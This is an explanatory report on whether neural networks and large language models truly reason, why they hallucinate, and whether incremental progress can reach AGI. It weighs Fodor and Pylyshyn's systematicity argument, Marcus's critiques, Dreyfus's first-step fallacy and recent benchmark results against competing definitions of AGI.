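# Reasoning and hallucination in large neural networks, and whether incremental progress leads to artificial general intelligence

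## What the criticism claims and the background it needs

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers tune using examples instead of setting by hand. They underlie most of the AI in wide use today, including chatbots. Critics of deep learning, which means building networks with many layers, have made much the same complaint for years. They say that networks recognise patterns well but reason poorly and state falsehoods fluently, so improving them step by step will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means a system that can do or learn the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

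The complaint runs three claims together:

1. Neural networks succeed only at narrow pattern recognition.
2. Large models reason badly and hallucinate.
3. Incremental gains will not add up to AGI.

Critics often present these claims as if each supported the next, but each needs separate evidence. Even if today's networks only match patterns and regularly invent facts, further improvements might fix both faults. The forecast about AGI would then be wrong, although the criticism of present systems was right. Progress could also stall short of AGI even if networks reason well and seldom err, for instance because a network cannot keep learning after training, or because developers run out of data or money.

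In this report, a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model, such as a reference, with volume and page numbers, to a journal article that does not exist. Answering "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong guess offered as a guess. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the psychologists' word "confabulation" and class the fault as a failure of memory retrieval, which they score separately from reasoning. That seems right, because a model can reason validly from an invented fact or badly from true ones, and fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

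### How a network learns from examples

Suppose a program has to tell lemons from limes in photographs. It measures only the yellowness of the fruit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that by a single weight *w* to get a lemon score. The score should be 1 for a lemon and 0 for a lime.

If *w* starts at 0.2, a lemon with yellowness 0.9 scores 0.18 when it should score 1, so the squared error is (0.18 − 1)² ≈ 0.67. Raising *w* would shrink this error at a rate of 2 × 0.82 × 0.9 ≈ 1.48 per unit of *w*. The training program therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of that rate, say a tenth, to about 0.35, and the same lemon now scores 0.31. A lime with yellowness 0.2 then scores 0.07 when it should score 0, so the program lowers *w* slightly. After many rounds *w* settles near 1.06, where the lemon scores 0.95 and the lime 0.21.

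The program now sorts the fruit, although nobody wrote a rule about lemons. But *w* holds nothing about lemons except their colour, so a tennis ball of the same yellowness would also score 0.95. Much of the argument over deep learning is about whether large networks are bigger versions of this program or a different kind of thing.

Real networks stack many layers of such units. Each layer's outputs pass through a simple non-linear step and feed the next layer, so later layers can respond to combinations of features, such as an edge or the outline of a leaf, that no single measurement captures. The training loop stays the same. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the usual procedure, which is to show the network a few examples, compute its outputs and errors, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat. By its account, a typical system of the time might have hundreds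 of millions of weights and as many labelled training examples.

### How predicting the next word yields a language model

A large language model is a large neural network that begins its training by predicting hidden next words in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Each prediction is compared with the word that was hidden, so nobody has to label the text first, as they would have to label a photograph "lemon" before a network could learn from it.

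Given the words "The capital of France is", the network produces a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The training program then adjusts the weights as it did for the lemons, and repeats this across the whole body of text. To write a sentence, software picks a word according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers later train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They also train reasoning models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

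Predicting words is a narrow task in form, but it may not produce narrow abilities. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers the task special because doing it well demands grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. For example, a network can better predict the last figure in a worked sum if it has some way of doing the sum. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that has mastered it has what it needs to develop much broader abilities. Humans are a poor guide to how language and reasoning are related in these models. Musser notes that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas language models show no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities.

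The same penalty allows hallucination because it measures how well the prediction fits the text and has no separate term for truth. A citation of an imaginary article can look just like a citation of a real one.

### The narrow successes that shaped the criticism

For most of the 2010s, the claim that neural networks are narrow accurately described the best ones. Three of them contributed most to this view.

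In 2012 a network soon nicknamed AlexNet sorted photographs into categories considerably better than earlier programs had. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports that the network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. On photographs held back for testing, its top answer was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five answers all missed the right category 17.0% of the time. AlexNet's only output was a score for each of the 1,000 categories, so it could not describe what a dog in a picture was doing or answer a question about it. It gave scores for the same categories even when a photograph showed something that belonged to none of them.

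*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, one to propose promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning, and a search procedure that used both to look ahead. The networks learned from games between human experts and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, 4–1.

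AlphaGo could only play Go. It could not play chess or explain a move in words. Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind built the program, wrote after the match that the field was "still a long way" from a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Scientific American reported that in 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. The training method was therefore more general than AlphaGo itself, though only within board games with fixed rules. Critics and defenders of deep learning often talk past each other here, because critics look at what a trained network can do, while defenders look at how many tasks the same training method can be used for.

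The third success was scientific, in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe a network that takes in the amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, and predicts the coordinates of every heavy atom. They entered it in CASP14, a blind assessment in 2020 that used structures laboratories had solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold also estimated the reliability of each part of its prediction, and these estimates tracked its accuracy fairly well. A neural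 network can therefore give fairly reliable confidence estimates, at least where the task is tightly defined and experiments supply the right answers.

*AlphaFold protein structure predictions* (Velankar, Kleywegt and Bateman, 2021) lists several limits of the original system, even within biology. It did not predict how a protein fits together with other proteins or with drug molecules. It gave only one possible shape for proteins that move between several, and it returned a folded structure even when a mutation would stop the protein from folding. Later versions addressed complexes and small molecules, but they remain specialist systems. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) and argues that the largest breakthroughs will need general systems.

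Large language models are not narrow in the way AlphaGo was, because one trained network can draft letters, write programs, translate and solve equations. The remaining criticism is that their abilities are uneven, which researchers call jagged intelligence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The report's data run to about March 2026, and particular gaps of this kind tend to close. The comparison still shows that a model's success at something people find hard is weak evidence that it will succeed at something they find easy.

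### Three definitions of AGI

Whether incremental progress leads to AGI depends on what counts as AGI, and there is no agreed definition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues say in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that no clear framework exists even for measuring progress. Three definitions matter most for this dispute.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes newer company principles that put more emphasis on present-day concerns. The charter's definition depends on how well a system performs at work, regardless of how it acquired its abilities, so a machine that had memorised a procedure for every job would qualify.

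The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The machine with the memorised procedures would not meet this definition, because it could not learn a new job.

A third approach compares systems with skilled people across many fields. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a version in 2023 that rates breadth and performance separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the scheme, in which "expert" performance means reaching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Expert-level AGI is a general system that reaches this level over a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo far exceeded this level of skill but ranked lowest on breadth.

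How close current models are to artificial general intelligence depends heavily on the standard used. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of deep learning, require only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. On-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven points out of ten, while the ability to store new long-term memories stayed at zero. They state that their score does not predict how much work a system could automate.

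GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how one system can meet one standard and miss another. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. By this test's measure of learning efficiency, Astra did better than people. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects OpenAI's own figures for tests closer to paid work, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These figures come without human scores, so they don't prove that people would do better, but they are hardly evidence that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

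Astra's score on the games depended on its harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs and stores its notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's plainer standard one. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, while its definition of AGI refers to *any* skill. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

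Much of the best-known criticism concerns models several generations older than the leading models of December 2026, which solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier of mathematics problems, learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, and carry out many multi-step tasks on a computer unaided. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says that an unreleased model generated the proof and that Astra was then used to formalise and verify it.

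## The case that neural networks match patterns and do not reason

The oldest part of this criticism predates deep learning and does not rest on any model's test scores. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain an obvious feature of human thought. Marcus, who was testing networks by the late 1990s, made the related argument that networks will not reach general intelligence unless developers combine them with something else.

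### The systematicity argument

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think certain others. They contrast knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. A tourist could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

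Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If a mind represents "John loves Mary" by fitting three symbols into the pattern *person, verb, person*, it can use the same symbols and pattern to represent "Mary loves John". But in the networks they had in mind, one unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves Mary and an unrelated unit for the thought that Mary loves John, so a designer could include one without the other.

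The same goes for inference. A network of this kind might infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and one other person went, or that he and three others went, but not from one saying that he and two others went. People don't have gaps like that, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that human thinking operates on structured symbols.

They accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. But they argued that nothing about networks as such guarantees systematic behaviour or explains why all human minds show it.

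Symbols may not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Aizawa's reply that a machine can have symbols for John, Mary and loving, and be able to represent John's loving Mary, without being able to represent Mary's loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that someone could build such a machine, but point out that the builder would have to add a special restriction to stop it from representing Mary's loving John, whereas a network can have such gaps without one. That seems a fair defence, but it weakens the argument to a claim about what each kind of system does by default. Engineers don't need a guarantee if training reliably produces the behaviour.

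### A network trained to be systematic

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) set out to show that a neural network can be trained to generalize systematically. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on the neighbouring words. In one, "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. A learner who is then told that "wif" means a green circle should work out that "wif fep" means three green circles.

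Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 short episodes rather than on one language. Each episode had its own randomly generated rules, some worked examples and some questions. The network therefore practised learning new words and combining them, a form of meta-learning (learning to learn). It had a standard design with only about 1.4 million parameters, and its weights stayed fixed during the test.

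On a language reserved for testing, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the worked examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. Part of the resemblance came from the training data, because Lake and Baroni had added the kinds of mistakes people make, at roughly the human rate. When they always took the network's most probable answer, its best run got every answer right.

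Practice also greatly reduced errors on an older benchmark, where the task was to turn instructions such as "walk twice" into actions, with a single training example of the word "jump". A network with ordinary training got 99.27% of the new combinations with "jump" wrong, compared with 0.22% for the same design after meta-learning. But the meta-trained network got every item wrong when the answers had to be longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, but won't by itself enable a standard network to handle episodes that don't.

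Two later papers found that the practice had to be very close to the test. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the languages' underlying operations, ignoring the arbitrary labels. Of the 200 languages used to check the network during development, 179 had a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, so memory could explain part of the network's success. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave 100 new strings in the test language to a version of the network trained only on correct answers. It always got 51 right, whatever the colours and labels, and always failed on 25.

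They also varied the operations. Training had covered only operations that produce between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Limited memory can't explain the failure on "repeat once", which means leaving the circle alone. When they retrained a network without any operations that produce four circles, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though it had practised with three and five.

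These results badly weaken the claim that Lake and Baroni had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They are much weaker evidence about today's leading models, which are far larger and are trained on far more varied material. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, which is poor for a model trained on so much text, but that result is from 2023.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that large language models show much less of the piecemeal ability that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. For example, a model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination it is unlikely to have seen in training. Even with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in the training data. They grant that trivial changes, such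 as capital letters or misspellings, can still alter a model's behaviour in ways that look piecemeal.

They also point out that people are not fully systematic. Lake and Baroni's participants got about one answer in five wrong, and in about a quarter of those errors they treated every word as a single circle, even though some words were operations. World knowledge interferes with judgments of logic in both people and language models. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it sounds fine because its conclusion is true.

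Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished an ability from the memory and attention needed to use it. Most readers give up on "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although they know all the grammar it uses. Defenders of networks can explain errors in the same way, and critics who accept this explanation for people should also consider it for networks. One test is to provide more time and working space. Someone who gets a long multiplication wrong in their head will usually get it right on paper. If a network's errors also disappear when it can write out its steps, they look more like human slips than a missing ability.

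### Why a network might fail outside its training examples

Marcus argues that such failures occur because networks interpolate but do not extrapolate. They give good answers for cases that lie among their training examples and fail on cases beyond them. His main illustration is a 1997 experiment, which he recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He trained small networks on the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which returns the number it receives. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and all the training examples were even. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

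A simplified network with four inputs, four outputs and no layers between them shows why. Each output is the sum of the four inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Suppose the training examples are 2 (0010), 4 (0100), 8 (1000) and 12 (1100), and every weight starts at 0.1.

1. As with the lemons, training changes a weight in proportion to the error times the input. The last digit of an even number is always 0, so the weights leading from the last input never change and stay at 0.1.
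2. The first three outputs learn to copy the first three inputs. The weight from each input to its matching output rises to 1, and the other weights between these units fall to 0.
3. The last output should be 0 in every training example, so its weights from the first three inputs also fall to 0.
4. Given 6 (0110), a new even number, the network returns 0110, which is right.
5. Given 15 (1111), the first three outputs are each 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which rounds to 1. The last output is only 0.1, which rounds to 0. The answer is 1110, or 14.

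Marcus's networks had an extra layer between input and output, but the weights from the last input would have stayed unchanged there too. He reports that adding more units or layers did not help. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), people given the same task usually copy the odd numbers without trouble.

According to Marcus, people succeed because they grasp a rule with a variable. The *x* in *f*(*x*) = *x* can stand for any number, including kinds of number they have never seen. The network has no variable, only a separate set of weights for each digit. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus makes the general point that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

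The experiment illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't prove that it affects networks in general. The training examples fit two rules equally well, "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". Logic alone gives no reason to choose the first, so people must bring a preference for it to the task. Designers can give networks a similar preference. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one digit applies to all of them. This network extends the identity function to odd numbers and to longer numbers. Another design in the same paper first converts the digits into a single quantity, and then handles odd and even numbers in the same way.

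Whether a network can extend a rule to new inputs also depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) considers a learner that is told AA and GG are good words and AG is a bad one, and must then judge words made from the unseen letters Y and Z. The learner cannot extend the rule if each letter has its own unit, but it partly can if letters share units.

Marcus grants that convolution solves one class of these problems, such as recognising an object that has moved across a picture, but says that the solution is not general. The designer supplies part of the rule by hand by making all positions share weights. Developers of large language models mostly make the training data so broad that few questions fall far outside it. A current chatbot has been trained on countless odd numbers and copies them without difficulty. A critic would say that broader data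 only moves the limit of what the models can handle. A defender may reply that the limit doesn't matter if most of what people want done falls within it.

The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is also hard to define. In geometry, a new case counts as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training examples, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 measurements per example, a new case almost never falls inside the hull. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, so a network that recognises a new photograph is extrapolating by this definition. Marcus often means only that networks do badly on cases unlike their training data, and the result does not refute that. But critics then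 need another way to measure how unlike the training data a case is, and they must be able to apply it before seeing whether the network fails, because otherwise they could count any success as interpolation.

### What Marcus predicted in 2018 and 2022

In the 2018 paper, Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning. He wrote that it needs too much data, transfers poorly to changed tasks, handles nested structure badly, struggles with inferences that a text leaves unstated and is opaque. He also wrote that it makes little use of prior knowledge, does not inherently distinguish causes from correlations, relies on the world staying stable, is easily fooled and is difficult to engineer with.

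Marcus had good evidence for several of these claims at the time. One program that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. The average accuracy of sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. On causation, Marcus observed that height and vocabulary increase together as children grow. A network can easily learn this correlation, but nothing in it represents the fact that teaching a child words will not make the child taller.

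Marcus's forecast was cautious. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that reaching AGI would require other techniques as well. He gave no date, and he said that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and should not be abandoned.

A more specific expectation in the paper has held up poorly. Marcus considered systems that learn without human labels, including by predicting the next frame of a film, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Language models are pretrained in a similar way, by predicting words instead of frames, and this led to large advances in open-ended inference. Marcus's examples of questions beyond deep learning included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which any current chatbot can answer. He also said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as "a *schmister*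 is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21", but users now routinely teach chatbots new terms this way.

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine *Nautilus*, criticized scaling. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models got better at predicting text, in a regular pattern, as developers gave them more data. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding, and that the pattern was an observation that might stop holding. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing reports that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought AI would very likely have to return to manipulating symbols, and expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs.

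The essay's examples come from the models of its time. When OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a story in which someone poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected that the networks lost because they could not memorise dungeons that were always new. The result is fair evidence about the networks that competed, but five years later it is weak evidence about models such as GPT-6 Astra, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

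Both texts are hard to score because they use "perhaps" and "may". Marcus says in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he was agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be, and argues that events have since borne the essay out. Because his forecast allows any number of further advances, a great deal of progress could occur without disproving it.

The broader claim that networks do not reason is even harder to assess because its proponents mean different things by it. For Goodale and Mascarenhas, systematicity depends on what explains a system's behaviour, so even a perfect test score would not settle whether the system is systematic. That is a reasonable position in cognitive science, but it has little bearing on definitions of AGI based only on what a system can do or learn.

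In 2014 Marcus first proposed a behavioural test in which a system must watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that success with films absent from the training data would leave him "genuinely impressed", though he did not commit to agreeing that the system reasons. Griffiths and colleagues want tasks that differ sufficiently from the training data and put people and machines on an equal footing. A tester needs to know what was in the training data to apply either standard, and outsiders mostly do not know this for the leading commercial models. Tests written after a model's training ended partly solve this problem, though a new question can still closely resemble an old one.

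### The remedies critics propose

Marcus's remedy is the neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. In the Nautilus essay he explains symbol manipulation with an example from algebra. Given *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* = 12, a program binds the variable *y* to 12, adds 2 and gets 14. The procedure works equally well for values nobody has tried before, a generality the identity network lacked. In a hybrid, the network might read the prices on a photographed receipt, despite creases and bad handwriting, and pass them to a program that adds them correctly however large they are.

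Marcus argues that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, that symbols make arithmetic and logic more reliable, and that people can inspect them more easily than millions of weights. He counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because of its search procedure, and AlphaFold because its designers built in ways of representing molecular structure. He concedes that purely symbolic systems did poorly at recognising images and speech. He doesn't think a hybrid would be enough either, and told Hoffmann that it would not give us systems that can watch something and build a structured account of how it works.

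How much Marcus's remedy departs from current practice depends on how broadly "neurosymbolic" is defined. Many commercial systems now use a language model that writes short programs and runs them to do calculations, which combines a network with explicit rules. If these systems count as neurosymbolic, developers have adopted part of the remedy while continuing to improve the same networks, and the need for symbols is no longer an argument against incremental progress. If the symbols have to be inside the model's own reasoning, the remedy is more radical and has been tested much less.

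Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly mocked the 2022 essay. But LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, partly because he expects their errors to multiply as they generate text. He proposes using a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. The 2018 paper describes an early form, which is trained on videos to predict each frame from the one before, so the videos themselves supply the right answers. LeCun has since proposed a fuller version that also takes a possible action as an input. It predicts a summary of the scene instead of every pixel, because details such as the flicker of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant.

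A robot that has to move a cup across a table would feed several possible pushes into its world model, reject those predicted to end with the cup on the floor, and carry out the best of the rest. Comparing its predictions with the results of its actions could also help a system learn causes. If it only watches children grow, it sees height and vocabulary rise together, but if it can also give vocabulary lessons, it could find out that they leave height unchanged.

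Marcus objected in 2018 that a network trained on video would still need huge amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables. LeCun thinks a network can learn the structure it needs from prediction, without anyone building in symbols. The success of text prediction since then makes that idea look more plausible than it did in 2018, but it also counts against LeCun's view that text is a dead end.

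## The case that incremental progress does not lead to general intelligence

Marcus and LeCun each think that language models are the wrong design, and each proposes another. An older objection, which requires no alternative design, is that even impressive success at some tasks doesn't guarantee that more work of the same kind will lead to general intelligence. Critics call assuming otherwise the first-step fallacy.

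### From a dictionary to the moon

The term comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced each word or phrase of a text with its counterpart in another language. Many researchers thought that a proper translator would soon follow. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion in a report that Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest, and the few remaining were very hard.

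One hard problem in machine translation was choosing a word's meaning from its context. To translate "The pig is in the pen", a program has to work out that "pen" means an enclosure. People do this without noticing, because they know roughly how big pigs and writing pens are. A longer dictionary doesn't help, since it only adds meanings to choose from. Five government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years, and in 1966 a report for the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was no predictable prospect of a useful system.

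Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in other parts of AI. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1959, solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. Larger problems quickly exhausted the computer's memory, and by 1967 its developers had abandoned it. Two other researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

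His brother Stuart, an engineer, later told the story with a monkey. As the monkey climbs a tree, it gets closer to the moon, so it is improving on a relevant measure. But it can't keep improving in the same way after it reaches the top of the tree.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, brought the argument to deep learning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes Hubert Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the first-step fallacy, the assumption that AI research has been inching along a continuum towards real AI from the start, so that any improvement counts as progress. The first of her own four fallacies is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and others described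 GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell argues that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people tend to assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI.

The other three fallacies she identifies are assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, using words such as "read" and "understand" that make programs sound more capable than they are, and treating intelligence as separable from the body.

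### A weak form and a strong form

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. AI systems have succeeded at certain tasks and keep getting better at them.
2. They could do this even if some obstacle ahead will stop the methods they use.
3. So their success does not by itself show that the same methods lead to general intelligence.
4. There is such an obstacle, namely common sense, and nobody can overcome it by degrees.
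5. So the same methods will not lead to general intelligence.

The weak form stops at step 3. It is a point about inference, so no later result can refute it. Someone who spends their savings on lottery tickets and wins was still wrong to expect the purchase to make them rich. If a successor to today's models turns out to be an AGI, solving a river-crossing puzzle in 1959 will still have been no reason to expect one.

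But success can still be evidence under the weak form. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that current methods lead to AGI, and you expect a champion chess program with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. When the program appears, your estimate should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If another result had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, seeing it should raise your estimate from 50% to 75%. So the successes to look for are those that would be surprising if the obstacle were real.

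The strong form of the argument, steps 4 and 5, is a prediction and could turn out to be wrong. Dreyfus made a similar prediction about chess. In 1972 he reported that a program called MacHack had stopped improving, and wrote that this was unsurprising given the limits of digital computers. MacHack had once examined 26,000 alternatives for a single move, whereas a person considers one or two hundred at most. Dreyfus saw no way for a program to cope with the rapidly growing number of possible moves without a human player's grasp of the whole board. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching far more positions than MacHack could.

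The history of machine translation supports the critics better. The mechanical dictionary never grew into a good translator. Today's chatbots translate well using neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. In 1972, Dreyfus had suggested that the field might need "entirely different techniques" instead of greater effort. Bar-Hillel was therefore right about his colleagues' approach, although those who saw no prospect of useful machine translation were eventually wrong. The dispute over general intelligence is about whether language models can be improved until they reach it, or will have to be replaced as the mechanical dictionary was.

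Critics don't always make clear whether they are defending the weak or the strong form of this case. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises Mitchell's first fallacy as the idea that progress in a particular domain is ultimately progress towards general AI. Mitchell is defending only the weak form if she means that this idea is unproven, but something much closer to the strong form if she means that it is false. Her paper mostly supports the weaker reading, since it leaves open whether more layers and more data could produce understanding.

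### Why common sense seemed out of reach

Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, the everyday understanding that lets people see what matters in a situation. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus explained why they did not expect researchers to give machines common sense incrementally. Around 1970, programmers at MIT had built "microworlds", small artificial domains with everything irrelevant left out. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, obeyed commands about a simulated set of blocks. Researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and then combine them until they covered ordinary life.

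Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that ordinary life can't be divided into separate microworlds. Suppose a program knows everything about shops, including prices, queues and payment. If a customer drops her basket and runs for the door because she smells smoke, the program also needs to know about fire and fear to make sense of what she does. Adding a microworld for fires would not be enough, because she might instead run out after remembering that she had left her child in the car. According to the brothers, activities such as business and theatre only make sense against a background of shared human concerns, and a program would need that background before it could properly understand any of them.

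They also doubted that common sense consists of facts at all. A child who plays with water and sand every day for years learns how they behave from many examples, and may never have anything like a theory of liquids. When researchers tried to write this knowledge down as rules, the rules either required more common sense to interpret or became too complicated for anyone to believe a child used them.

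That reasoning is a stronger objection to hand-written rules than to neural networks, which learn from cases as the child does. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted this but expected networks to have a different problem, because training examples alone never determine how to generalise, as with Marcus's even numbers. A designer can exclude unwanted generalisations in advance, but the network then relies on the designer's judgment, which won't carry over to a new setting. They suggested that a network might need human desires, emotions and a humanlike body before it generalised as people do.

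Mitchell instead doubted gradual progress because networks often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Her later essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) gives the example of a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. A higher score on those photographs would not have meant a better grasp of cancer. In 2021 Mitchell thought machines would need infants' basic knowledge of objects, space, time, causes and other agents, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

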